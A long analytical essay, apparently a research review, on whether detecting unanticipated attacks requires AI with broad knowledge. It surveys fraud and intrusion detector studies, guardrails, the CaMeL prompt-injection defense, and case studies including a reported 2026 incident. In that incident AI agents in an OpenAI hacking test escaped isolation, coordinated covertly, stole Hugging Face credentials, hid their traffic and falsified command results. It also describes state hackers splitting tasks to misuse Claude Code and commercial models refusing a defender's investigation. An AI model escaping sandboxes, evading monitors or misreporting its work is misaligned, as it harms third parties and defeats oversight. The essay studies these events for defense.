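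### General and specialized detectors

Scam detection provides some of the better evidence that broad knowledge helps. In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026) compared general language models with BERT, a much smaller language model they trained for this task on 1,200 labeled messages. Each model labeled messages as scam, clean or uncertain. BERT scored 0.59 on 300 messages from the same sources as its training data, close to the 0.61 that Llama 3.1 70B, a general model, scored on the researchers' full collection. When a security company repeated the test on 59,991 of its own messages, BERT's score fell to 0.39, while Llama scored 0.60.

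Llama's result is less impressive than it looks, because its lead over a program that always answers "scam" shrank from 14 points in the researchers' own collection to 8 on the company's messages. The scores equal the share of correct answers, and 52% of the company's messages were scams, so that program would have scored 0.52 on them, compared with 0.47 on the researchers' collection. The general model did handle the new source much better than BERT, which scored below 0.52. But a new source of messages is not a new class of scam, and BERT might have recovered with some training on the company's data.

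An experiment on card fraud had the opposite result. In *Reinforcement Learning of Large Language Models for Interpretable Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models by trial and error on 4,900 online orders from 2023, rewarding verdicts that matched the bank's. They tested these models and eight larger general-purpose ones on 5,000 orders from the first half of 2024, of which 9.6% were fraudulent. The best of the trained models had an F1 of 0.36, catching 43% of the frauds and wrongly flagging 10% of honest orders.

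The general models, which had no labeled examples, scored between 0.12 and 0.18. Flagging every order would have scored 0.18, and only one of the eight models beat that, by a slight margin. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 31% of the fraudulent orders and 30% of the legitimate ones, so an order it flagged was hardly more likely to be fraudulent than one it didn't.

Lin and colleagues attribute this to poor calibration. They think the general models often detect the right signs, such as a long distance between the buyer and the delivery address, but weight them wrongly for this market. A badly placed alarm threshold is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Claude flagged fraudulent and honest orders at nearly the same rate. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning modes because a payment system has to answer quickly, so the general models might have done better with more time. The later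 orders also may not have contained any new kind of fraud.

Specialized detectors also did better in two studies of network data. In *Evaluating Language Models For Threat Detection in IoT Security Logs* (2025), conventional classifiers trained on logs from connected devices made no mistakes, while the best result from a general model given no examples was an F1 of 0.40. The perfect score suggests that the attacks were very easy to tell from ordinary traffic. *From Flows to Words* (2025) tested a language model on 200 records of network traffic. It reached an F1 of about 0.78, but conventional methods were faster and more stable. The researchers balanced the records between the classes, which is far from the base rate on a real network.

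*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) found that general models recognized harmful use of chatbots better than systems that companies had built specifically for this job. GPT-4 had the highest overall score, 0.926, and even the best specialized system scored below the top general models. The specialized systems tended to flag text that resembled known attacks on chatbots and miss harmful content in an unfamiliar format. Of all the comparisons between general and specialized detectors, this one comes closest to what we would expect if the challenge to bounded services were correct.

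The difference is likely due to the source of the relevant knowledge. Someone who has read widely can often tell what a request for dangerous instructions would lead to. But whether a delivery distance of 500 kilometers is suspicious depends on a particular shop's customers, and general reading reveals little about them. If this is right, unanticipated attacks could favor either type of detector, since recognizing an order for a valve that will leak requires general knowledge, while recognizing a slightly odd pattern of payments requires knowledge of the particular customers.

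None of these comparisons held out a whole class of attacks, so they show more about how well detectors work on new sources and later periods than about how well they work on attacks nobody had described.

### Simple and complex detectors

Another group of detectors comes closer to this condition because they learn only from ordinary activity and need no examples of attacks. They use a record of which programs, files and network connections on a computer acted on which others, and they flag departures from what normally happens.

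Researchers have built increasingly complex detectors of this type and reported nearly perfect results. In *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt eight of these detectors in one framework and compared them with a small neural network. The small network matched or beat the best of the eight on five of seven datasets from DARPA, the US defense department's research agency.

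In *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bilot and Pasquier (2025) describe the small network, Velox, which turns the names of files, commands and network addresses into numbers and then predicts which operation connects two items. If the prediction is badly wrong, Velox treats the operation as suspicious. They also explain why the earlier results looked so good. Some systems had learned from the test data, and their designers had tuned their own systems but not the competing ones. Earlier researchers had also counted thousands of items as malicious in attacks where a manual check found between 41 and 123, so a system could get credit for flagging harmless activity near an attack.

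*How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test on four of the DARPA datasets. The researchers kept the final period of each dataset entirely separate and set each learned detector's threshold at the highest score it had given to ordinary activity. They also tested an allowlist, which flags any process (a running program) whose name or location did not appear in training. The allowlist works like default-deny, except that it raises an alarm instead of blocking the process, and it requires no learning beyond making a list.

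| Dataset | Share of descriptive fields filled in | F1 of the allowlist | F1 of the best learned detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cadets | 24% | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| FiveDirections | 42% | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| Trace | 53% | 0.107 | 0.008 |
| Theia | 87% | 0.273 | 0.251 |

The allowlist had the best F1 on all four datasets, but on three of them the scores were so low that the ranking means little. A detector with a low F1 can still be useful. On Cadets, 88% of the processes that Velox flagged belonged to an attack, though it found well under 1% of the processes involved. One correct alarm may be enough to start an investigation, although the investigator would still have to find nearly all of the attack's processes.

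The detectors also raised false alarms at different rates. On Theia, the allowlist wrongly flagged 0.24% of honest processes. The best learned detector, a more complex model that the researchers built themselves and called Theseus, wrongly flagged only 0.01%. When they lowered Theseus's threshold to 60% of its original value, its F1 rose to 0.62 and its false alarm rate rose to only 0.03%. They found that threshold by trying different ones on the test period, so a defender would not have known in advance to choose it. Still, the result shows that a complex detector can be much better when the records contain enough detail. Velox performed far worse on the same dataset at every threshold they tried.

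The results would have looked very different on another common measure, the probability that a randomly chosen attack process scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. On Trace, a detector called Magic achieved 0.997 on this measure but caught nothing at its threshold. With 100,000 honest processes, a value of 0.997 means that about 300 of them outrank the average attack process, which makes the alarms useless even though the ranking is good.

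These results count against the claim that flagging a new attack requires a model of intent. The allowlist represents only names and locations, and Theseus learns only which things usually occur together. Both flagged attacks without having been given descriptions of them, although Guerra and colleagues used some attacks to choose which version of each learned detector to keep.

But the allowlist would flag a newly installed accounting program just as readily, and it cannot flag an attack that uses only familiar programs, such as the purchasing theft. The DARPA attacks may also be unusually easy to detect, since Bilot and Pasquier cite research that found artificial background activity and overly conspicuous attacks in the datasets.

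### Unfamiliar software and unlisted harms

Microsoft's Project Ire tests a general model on files that other detectors could not handle. The system combines language models with tools for taking software apart to decide whether a file is malicious. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* reports a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.83 on public collections of Windows drivers. The system also produced the first case at Microsoft, by a human or a machine, strong enough to justify automatically blocking a particular piece of malware from an advanced hacking group.

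A second test used about 4,000 files that Microsoft's automated systems had not classified and that were waiting for human experts. According to TechRound, the system had not encountered any of these files in training. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported a precision of 0.89, a false alarm rate of 4% and a recall of 0.26, meaning the system caught about a quarter of the malware. That is a useful result on files that other tools could not classify.

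The high precision depends on the share of files that are malicious, though. The three figures imply that this share was about 55%. If only 1% of the files had been malicious, the same recall and false alarm rate would have given a precision of about 6%. Project Ire is thus better suited to checking files after other tools have removed most of the harmless ones than to scanning everything.

It is hard to say how much of this success comes from general knowledge. The system could also investigate by choosing which tools to run, whereas a simple classifier examines the file only once. In addition, a file can be new without containing a new kind of attack. To measure the effect of general knowledge, Microsoft would have to give the same tools and time to a model trained only on data about software.

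Anthropic has used a general model to look for harms that nobody has listed. Its system, which Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, monitors how people use an AI that can operate a computer. A language model summarizes individual interactions and then summarizes the summaries, which can reveal harms that appear only in aggregate. A user who asks the AI to click a button on a website may be testing the site, but thousands of similar requests might be part of a scheme to defraud advertisers by faking interest in their ads.

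A rule that counted clicks could catch this fraud, but somebody would have had to think of it first. The summaries do not require anyone to name the harm in advance, so the approach is more relevant to unanticipated attacks than most detectors are. Its advantage could come from the model's broad knowledge or from looking at many clicks together, since no detector that judged each click separately could find the pattern. Sumers and colleagues present the work as early research, and their description of a promising use of a general model is much weaker evidence than a controlled comparison would be.

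### Judging by a new written policy

A guardrail is a component that blocks any action or answer whose estimated risk of harm is too high. Most guardrails learn a fixed idea of harm from labeled examples. Others read a written policy each time they make a judgment, so an operator can change the policy without retraining the guardrail.

In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) built a guardrail of this kind around a debate. The system first retrieves the policy passages that seem most relevant to a chatbot's answer. One language model then argues that the answer is dangerous, another defends it, and a third reads the debate and gives two scores from 1 to 3, one for breaking the policy and one for the practical harm that could follow. An answer with a total score of 5 or 6 counts as unsafe.

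To test whether the system could handle a new task, the researchers replaced its chatbot policy with Wikipedia's policy on vandalism and gave it 100 edits, half of them vandalism. It classified 90% correctly. A model that OpenAI had built to follow written policies did equally well, and the general model underlying OpenAI's scored 86%. A difference of four edits in a hundred could easily be due to chance. The edits come from a 2010 collection, so the models' training data may have included both them and the policy. In a second test, a legal expert reviewed the system's verdicts and reasoning in 33 privacy and copyright cases, and agreed with 94% of them.

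This is good evidence that a general model can apply rules it was not specifically trained to enforce. However, an attack that a written policy describes in general form has already been anticipated. The limitation is clear in the scoring, where an answer that breaks no written rule gets 1 for policy and at most 3 for practical harm. The total is then at most 4, which the system labels "borderline", however much harm the system predicts.

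The researchers also measured how much the policy text affected accuracy. On one set of attacks against chatbots, a version based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was right 81.7% of the time without any policy. Adding one organization's policy raised accuracy to 84.0%, and adding a second organization's policy raised it to 88.7%. For a version based on Llama, the first policy lowered accuracy by a point, but both policies together raised it by about four. Suleymanov and colleagues conclude that the quality of the policy limits how well the system can perform.

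### Limiting harm without recognizing the attack

CaMeL, a 2025 design for AI agents, protects against prompt injection without trying to recognize attacks. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a supplier's catalog.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the design. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model reads untrusted material such as the catalog, but it cannot use any tools. A separate program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against a security policy. If the catalog contains an instruction to send money, the model that reads it cannot do so, and the program will block a payment to an account number that came from the catalog if the policy forbids it.

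On AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for testing agents against such attacks, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks and completed a comparable share of the tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) likewise describes CaMeL as substantially more secure than three simpler defenses, and its loss of usefulness as comparatively modest. Part of this loss probably occurs because CaMeL makes its plan before reading the data, which makes a task hard when the next step depends on what an email says. The loss should shrink as language models get better at planning and writing code.

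A firm can therefore get most of the protection it wants against prompt injection without judging intent. The firm also avoids the base-rate problem, because the system does not have to find ten attacks among 10 million events. The equivalent of a false alarm is a legitimate task that the policy blocks. But CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so if the dishonest purchasing clerk asked it to split the packaging order into three, it would write a plan to do so.

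### Breadth, context, computation and data

An experiment can show that broad knowledge improved a result only if it varies that knowledge and keeps everything else the same. Several experiments instead isolate another possible cause.

The language model Qwen improved from an F1 of 0.28 to 0.91 on the device logs when its instructions included a few examples. Its general knowledge was the same both times, so the gain came from context. CourtGuard's improvement with a second policy also came from context.

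In Lin and colleagues' experiments on card fraud, relevant training data helped far more than general knowledge. Training on a few thousand relevant orders raised the F1 of the model with 4 billion parameters from 0.16 to 0.36, while much larger models with more general knowledge but without that training scored 0.18 or below.

Extra computation had less consistent effects. A second round of debate in CourtGuard slightly lowered its accuracy with one language model, from 89.3% to 88.7%, and raised it with another, from 85.7% to 87.0%. In the fraud experiment, models limited to short answers improved much less with training than those that could write longer explanations. Either the limit on length or a difference in instructions could explain this result, because the short-answer models were also given a list of warning signs from fraud experts, while the others had to find the signs without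 one.

No experiment isolates breadth so cleanly, but the scam study comes closest by comparing two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The larger model has more knowledge, but it also does more computation for each word. With the same simple instructions, the smaller model scored 0.50 and the larger one 0.61. Giving the smaller model a list of twelve common signs of a scam raised its score to 0.57, which closed about two thirds of the gap. *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (2026) found a similar pattern in security logs. Retrieving relevant background helped a weaker model more than a stronger one, so retrieval seemed to partly substitute for a more capable model.

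This substitution favors narrow services in ordinary defensive work, because a firm can give a cheap detector the context it lacks. It helps less against unanticipated attacks, because a list of common signs describes past attacks and nobody has such a list for a new kind of attack. Broad knowledge might be most valuable in these cases, which the experiments have not tested.

A better experiment would train two models of the same size on equal amounts of text, one only on purchasing, accounting and fraud, and the other on all subjects. Both would then classify the same records with the same tools and amount of computation, at the same false alarm rate. The attacks would include kinds of theft absent from both training sets, as well as sabotage such as the leaking valve. If the broader model caught more of the sabotage but no more of the thefts, that would support the view that the need for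 a general model depends on which harms the defender has to catch. If it also caught more of the thefts, broad knowledge would be useful even within a narrow task.

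## How real attacks that no rule described were noticed

Researchers have not run the experiment, but real attacks provide a rougher version of it. In four well-documented cases between 2020 and 2026, intruders got past the defenses and somebody noticed them anyway. None of these is a perfect example of an unanticipated attack, because defenders had long had rules for individual steps such as stolen passwords and network scans. But no rule described the route as a whole. The cases can therefore show what first made somebody suspicious, whether a narrow sensor could have detected the same thing, and what knowledge it took to conclude that it was an attack.

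### A second phone at FireEye

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that thousands of organizations use to monitor their networks. In 2020, hackers whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence inserted their own code into Orion's updates before SolarWinds signed them. A default-deny policy would have let the code run, since the signature was genuine and the customers had approved the program. The code waited up to two weeks before contacting the hackers and disguised its traffic as Orion's.

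FireEye, a security company that was itself a victim, exposed the operation that December. Kevin Mandia, then its chief executive, later described the first clue in interviews. Someone had logged in as an employee, and security staff noticed that the employee had two phones registered for login codes. They called the employee, who had not registered the second one.

A program that counts the phones registered to each account could have flagged the extra phone. It would also have flagged everyone who had just bought a new one, but a call to the employee is enough to tell a new phone from an intruder's, and the caller doesn't need to know anything about foreign spies. The call established only that somebody had broken in. To find out how, FireEye's investigators followed the intruders' traces back to a server running Orion, found no earlier traces, and finally decompiled Orion and read its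 code.

The US Justice Department had a cue months before FireEye did. As Kim Zetter reported in WIRED in 2023, the department noticed in May 2020 that a server running a trial copy of Orion was communicating with an unknown machine. It brought in Microsoft and Mandiant, which was then part of FireEye, and SolarWinds' engineers searched their own code for a flaw, but nobody found the backdoor. These people knew as much about such attacks as anyone, so even experts do not reliably get from a cue to a correct judgment. FireEye may have done better because it had a confirmed break-in to explain, which gave it a reason to keep looking after the likelier explanations had failed.

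### Half a second in XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free compression tool that comes with most versions of Linux. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent about two years earning the trust of its maintainer, gained the right to publish releases, and in February 2024 published one that contained a backdoor. On some systems, the program that handles remote logins loads the XZ compression library, so the backdoor could have given the attacker control of many servers.

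Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, found the XZ Utils backdoor while measuring something else. Freund announced the discovery on March 29, 2024, writing that logins on a test machine were using a surprising amount of processor time. Each login attempt took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund traced the extra time to the XZ compression library, and remembered that a memory-checking program had printed odd warnings a few weeks earlier.

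Both cues were narrow. An automated test that timed logins could have caught the delay, and the memory checker had reported errors. But a slow login usually means an ordinary bug, and when other developers ran into the memory errors, Jia Tan helped them with a fix.

The concealment convinced Freund that the code was malicious. The published release contained a script, absent from the project's public source code, that unpacked disguised instructions from files that looked like test data. An honest programmer has hardly any reason to do this, so by Bayes' rule it is very strong evidence of an attack. Freund called the code a backdoor before he knew exactly what it did. Because it ran before the login program had checked anyone's identity, he inferred that it probably gave somebody access. Other people worked out the details later.

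Freund wrote in the same message that he was not a security researcher. The knowledge that solved the case was deep, but nearly all of it was about software, and very little was about who Jia Tan was or what Jia Tan wanted.

### A campaign made of routine requests

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it judged to be Chinese state-sponsored had used its programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, an analysis by the security firm Irregular, explains how the group avoided notice. The group's software split each intrusion into small tasks, such as scanning a range of addresses or testing a password. Each task looked like something a security team might do on its own systems.

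Claude, a general model that knew a great deal about break-ins, was carrying out most of this one. But the attackers had told it that they were testing a client's defenses, and no single request clearly contradicted them. By Anthropic's account, the sustained activity eventually triggered detection, though Anthropic gave little detail about how it was detected. A program that counts requests could in principle have flagged this activity, since there were thousands of requests, at times several per second.

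Anthropic's investigators then took ten days to map the campaign, banning accounts and warning the targets as they went. They could examine the whole sequence of requests, whereas Claude had seen one task at a time during the attack. They also used Claude to analyze the data, so the same kind of model that had helped carry out the campaign helped expose it once people gave it the full record and asked a different question.

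### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, has the fullest documentation, because the victim, the company responsible and outside investigators all published accounts. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents taking the test were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from each other. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged messages through Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, and that about 700 joined the attack. (Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.)

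Early on Saturday, July 11, the agents uploaded a dataset that made one of Hugging Face's servers reveal its credentials, the passwords and keys that give access to other systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort real security signals from the daily noise, and correlating those signals revealed the compromise. The company later published a more detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to the summary in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several layers of monitoring produced signals during the attack, but the company did not combine them or raise their priority in time. The last recorded action came on Monday afternoon, more than two days after the first theft of credentials.

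The two accounts are compatible if the signals were combined late. They suggest that narrow sensors did respond and that combining their outputs was the harder part. Elastic, which sells security software, likewise matched each stage of the intrusion with detection rules its products already contained, such as those for access to stored credentials and connections to unusual destinations. Elastic did this afterwards, when it knew what to look for, and it has a commercial interest in the result.

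Here a general model took part before the judgment as well as after it. Once Hugging Face knew about the intrusion, it had AI agents analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. (It had to run an open model on its own computers because the commercial models it first tried refused to help.)

Hugging Face recognized the attack without knowing who the attacker was, which model was involved or what it wanted. It did not need to know the motive to see that a stranger should not be using its credentials. The agents were trying to get a good score on a test, which few defenders would have listed as a possible goal. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's timeline, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). Their exact motive remained uncertain even for people who could read the agents' reasoning. OpenAI describes the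 agents as looking for solutions to the tasks, whereas Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked.

### An alarm that responders explained away

OpenAI had its own warning signs before the break-in. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using a message board in Artifactory and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, a scan for ways to connect to other computers on the network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory both to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

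On July 5, after the agents' activity crashed Artifactory, responders discovered that somebody had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the weakness and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. The agents found another way out and broke into Hugging Face four days later.

These events do not fit the pattern in which a narrow anomaly starts an inquiry and broad understanding finishes it. On June 27 a narrow sensor raised the alarm and people with broad knowledge established many of the important facts, but they let the run continue. OpenAI does not explain why, but a likely reason is that the agents were taking a hacking test, which made hacking look normal. Knowing the context can make a defender worse at recognizing an attack if it suggests an innocent explanation. The information also did not reach the leaders responsible for detection and response, who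 OpenAI says did not know in early July about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered.

The last step, linking the intrusion to OpenAI's agents, required very little understanding. On July 19 a monitoring tool flagged unusual calls involving Artifactory's access roles, and the next day OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them, but Hugging Face had already canceled two because the intruder had used them. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI learned its own agents were responsible. A program could have found the match if someone had given it both companies' lists of credentials.

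| Case | First cue | What settled it | How long it took |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SolarWinds, at FireEye | Two phones on one account | A call to the employee, then a search of Orion's code | About nine months after the first infected updates |
| XZ Utils | Slow logins | Disguised code in the release | About five weeks after the first infected release |
| Espionage through Claude Code | Sustained activity | Requests reviewed as a sequence | Ten days to map the campaign |
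| Break-in, at Hugging Face | Signals from several monitoring tools | Correlation of the signals | More than two days after the first theft of credentials |
| Break-in, at OpenAI | Unauthorized messages and internet access in May | Matching credentials | About eight weeks after the first cue |

In nearly every case, a narrow sensor raised the first cue or could have. Freund and the investigators at FireEye and Anthropic then needed much more knowledge than such a sensor has, which gives some support to the view that judging a new attack takes understanding. But most of that knowledge was about computers and how people legitimately use them. None of these attacks was like the leaking valve, where the defender must know some chemistry to see the harm. The cases therefore give little support to the claim that the defender's world model must be general. They don't refute it either, because the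 people who made the judgments had general knowledge, and nobody can tell how they would have done without it.

### Campaigns in fragments

Irregular warns that more capable attackers could spread a campaign across several AI providers, so that each handles only part of it. They could also restart sessions that had begun to look suspicious, change tools, and mix in real defensive work.

Suppose that one customer in 10,000 is running an attack campaign and divides it among five providers. An attacker is four times as likely as an honest customer to send each fragment. A provider that sees one fragment should estimate about a 0.04% chance of an attack, which is too low to act on. If the fragments are independent, somebody who saw all five could multiply the ratios to get $4^5 = 1{,}024$, which would raise the probability to about 9%, high enough to justify an investigation.

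A careful attacker can do better. One provider might receive a request to list the machines on a network, and another a request to test some passwords. Both requests are routine, and the suspicious fact is that they concern the same company. If $x_i$ is what provider $i$ sees, it is possible that

$$P(\text{attack} \mid x_i) = P(\text{attack}) \quad \text{for every } i,$$

while $P(\text{attack} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_5)$ is close to 1. As with the thief who imitates honest clerks perfectly, a better model would not help any of the providers.

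The agents that attacked Hugging Face spread their traffic in a similar way. They sent commands and collected results through more than a hundred temporary addresses on a public web service, and through text-sharing sites and public datasets. They also used what looked like an ordinary request to have a screenshot service open a web page that fetched data, then read the data from the image it returned.

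But defenders had access to some of the evidence before they examined it. The agents posted Hugging Face's credentials on a message board inside OpenAI on July 11, and Hugging Face's investigation found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. A simple search of Hugging Face's logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets because the agents had scrambled their traffic. Once the investigators reproduced the scrambling method, they recovered four times as many. More skill helped in this case because the logs already contained the information.

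OpenAI now monitors the reasoning that its models write as they work, and says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is a hypothetical claim from the company at fault. If it is right, much of the benefit would come from a better record, since a victim cannot normally read an attacker's reasoning. Even that record was not entirely reliable, as Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified the results of commands in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, although only in small-scale tests.

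Irregular recommends that AI providers, large companies and governments share more information about suspicious patterns. It sells simulations of such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but the recommendation follows from the arithmetic. Sharing would give some defender access to the records of many organizations, including records of honest customers. This would expand both what an investigator can do and what they are allowed to do. A victim can partly manage without shared information, because the fragments of an attack come together on its own network. But Irregular points out that the activity may look like a busy engineer's work even there.

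### Attacks missing from the record

Published reports cover only attacks that somebody noticed. Suppose that half of 100 new attacks leave a narrow anomaly and half leave none, and that defenders find 20 of the first group and none of the second. Every published report would then describe an attack that left a narrow anomaly, although half of the attacks left none. The first half of the pattern in the table could therefore largely reflect which attacks defenders find. A detector with a better world model might catch some of the attacks that leave no narrow anomaly, but case reports wouldn't show this advantage until somebody used such a detector.

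The reports also mostly omit cues that people dismissed. The Justice Department's strange traffic and OpenAI's port sweep became known only because somebody later uncovered the attacks behind them. The reports don't count false alarms either. FireEye's staff may have called many employees about second phones before one denied registering the phone, and developers investigate slow programs every day without finding a backdoor. Without counts of dismissed cues and false alarms, we can't calculate how often such a cue indicates an attack, or how often experts judge one correctly.

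People also write these accounts after they know what happened, which makes the relevant clues look more obvious than they were. OpenAI acknowledges that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to a faster response. The organizations also have reputations to protect. Hugging Face's first statement emphasized that its AI had detected the intrusion, and the missed signals received more attention later. FireEye sells investigations, and Anthropic sells the model it used in its own investigation.

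The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents only partly reduces this problem. OpenAI chose the period examined and could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. Greenblatt's (2026) summary lists the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation among the subjects that the agreement excluded. Wijk and colleagues took no payment. They stand by their conclusions, but disclosed that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators had affected some of their drafting and editing decisions.

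According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents of this kind systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the results. If the logs included minor incidents and cues that somebody investigated and dismissed, they could be used to count how often each kind of cue was a false alarm. The logs would still omit attacks that left no cue.

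## Arguments over whether a general predictor of harm must be an agent

The people who recognized these attacks could also search servers, call employees and cancel credentials, so case reports cannot show whether a machine could have their general knowledge without the freedom to act. The challenge to bounded services assumes that a general model must also be an agent. That could mean that a system able to predict every kind of harm will develop its own goals, or that its owners will keep giving it more freedom because it works better that way. Most of the evidence on either claim consists of arguments about design.

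### Drexler's argument from translation

Drexler uses translation as an example to argue that a system can have broad knowledge and still perform a limited task. A translation system takes in one string of text and returns another. By 2019, Google had trained such systems on tens of millions of sentence pairs, and one design had 137 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Sentences with the same meaning in different languages produced similar patterns inside the network, which suggests that it represented meaning as well as words. It still did nothing except translate. The training data, the scoring and the computing budget kept it to that task, so nobody had to write a formal definition of translation.

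Drexler left open how many other tasks are like this. He expected broad knowledge to be harmless in a system that designs a city's transport, but thought it could create enormous risks in an autonomous corporation that maximizes profit without constraints.

Like a translation system, a detector that judges a record of events takes an input and returns an output, in this case an estimate of harm. But an attacker may write every invoice to fool the detector, while hardly anyone writes a text to fool its translator. This deception makes the detector less accurate without giving it a goal. When a forged invoice fools it, the detector returns an estimate that is too low, and then stops. However, a firm whose detector is repeatedly fooled has a reason to let it investigate, remember earlier cases and learn while in use, so attackers can indirectly lead the firm to make it more like an agent.

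A bigger problem is the lack of right answers to score the detector against. Developers can compare a machine's translation with a human's, but they can't check a verdict on an unanticipated attack until the harm occurs. They may therefore score the detector on what happens afterwards, such as how much money the firm loses. Unlike a detector scored on the accuracy of its labels, this one can improve its score by influencing people. Even a false alarm would help its score if it frightened a manager into freezing every order and so reduced losses.

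Drexler suggested a partial substitute for right answers. A system could learn what people would object to from the huge number of human reactions to events in news, novels, court records and advice columns. If it expected people to be concerned but was unsure whether they would approve, it could ask. In the valve example, though, people would obviously object to a chemical leak, and the hard part is predicting it. Drexler acknowledged that a model of approval may miss consequences that nobody predicted. He also thought approval might be fairly easy to model for self-driving cars but intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs.

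The comparison with translation therefore works for a judge whose developers score it on accuracy, but less well for the rest of defense, where the firm cares about results.

### Pressure to combine services and let them act

Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, argued that powerful services of the kind Drexler proposed are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. He doubted that complex tasks divide neatly, and used writing the essay as an example. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and update it as he went, and he could not see how separate services would share that work. He objected to requiring that humans specify or understand the modules, though not to modules themselves, because systems that learn their own internal structure already did better on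 much simpler tasks.

Ngo also worried about the "overseer" that would combine the services by assigning work to them. It would need broad knowledge, good planning and perhaps very long episodes to carry out its plans. If it had its own goal, it could use all the other services to pursue that goal.

The packaging theft supports Ngo's point about division, because separate services for suppliers, approvals and logs could each find an innocent explanation. But a judge can read all three reports and consider the steps together without directing the services that wrote them. Ngo's overseer corresponds to a component that decides which investigations to open and which accounts to freeze. A firm can restrict such a component to short episodes and a short list of actions, but nobody seems to have measured how much protection it loses by doing so.

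Restricting systems may be a greater disadvantage in defense than in business. Some of a translation company's competitors face the same restrictions it does, but attackers need not restrict their systems at all. Services that create risks could also arrive before services that reduce them, because a narrow system that finds weaknesses in software may be easier to build than one that recognizes every way of exploiting them.

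In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argued more generally that agents will beat "tool AIs", which only answer questions and leave every action to humans. Branwen argued that agents will win economically because they can act on their own, and will also become more intelligent because they can learn which data to study, how long to think about a problem and when to consult outside sources. These are all choices of action, and a tool that cannot make them will learn more slowly.

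The economic argument gives strong reason to expect that people will want to build agents, but it does not show that a predictor becomes one as its knowledge grows. It therefore supports the challenge only if "brings agency with it" is a claim about what owners will do. Even then, a firm may want agency in some places and not others. Language models got most of their broad knowledge by predicting fixed text, so a defender could use a very knowledgeable judge that never chose its training data. The economic argument is harder to answer for investigators and responders, whose job is to choose actions.

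A shorter essay, *Tools want to become agents*, describes another way for a tool to lead to an agent. Suppose somebody asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. The tool is one of those resources and may be unusually capable, so the best plan may be to let it act. A firm that asked how to stop the next theft might get this advice. The tool would act only if the firm followed it, and a judge that returns only a probability cannot give such advice. Drexler argued that developers can train an advisor to predict how well each option would work if the client chose it, which gives the advisor no reason to manipulate the choice, but a client under attack might still choose to let the tool act autonomously.

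### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to separate prediction from agency. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. The system would generate theories that fit the data and weigh them to answer questions. One proposed use is as a guardrail that predicts the harm other AI systems' actions would cause. This would require it to understand deception and theft, but a system can predict how a liar will behave without lying itself.

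Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) developed this into a partly formal safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They trace unwanted agency to two features of current training. Language models learn to imitate text by people who have goals, and companies then reward the answers that human evaluators like. Their design does not start from an existing language model.

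The core of the design is a predictor $Q$. It estimates how likely a statement $y$ is to be true, given other statements $x$. Its target is the Bayesian posterior

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n),$$

where $P_0$ is a broad prior over theories of how the world works and $D_n$ is a fixed set of $n$ records. Each record must be either a direct observation or a report that somebody said something. If the purchasing clerk writes that the warehouse is full, the record states that the clerk wrote this. Whether the warehouse really is full is a separate question, to which the predictor assigns a probability. The predictor therefore has to explain why the clerk wrote the message, perhaps as a lie, but has no reason to write like the clerk. A hidden instruction in a supplier's catalog similarly becomes a fact about what the catalog contained. Bengio and colleagues set out what this sorting of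 records must achieve, but have not provided an algorithm that does it.

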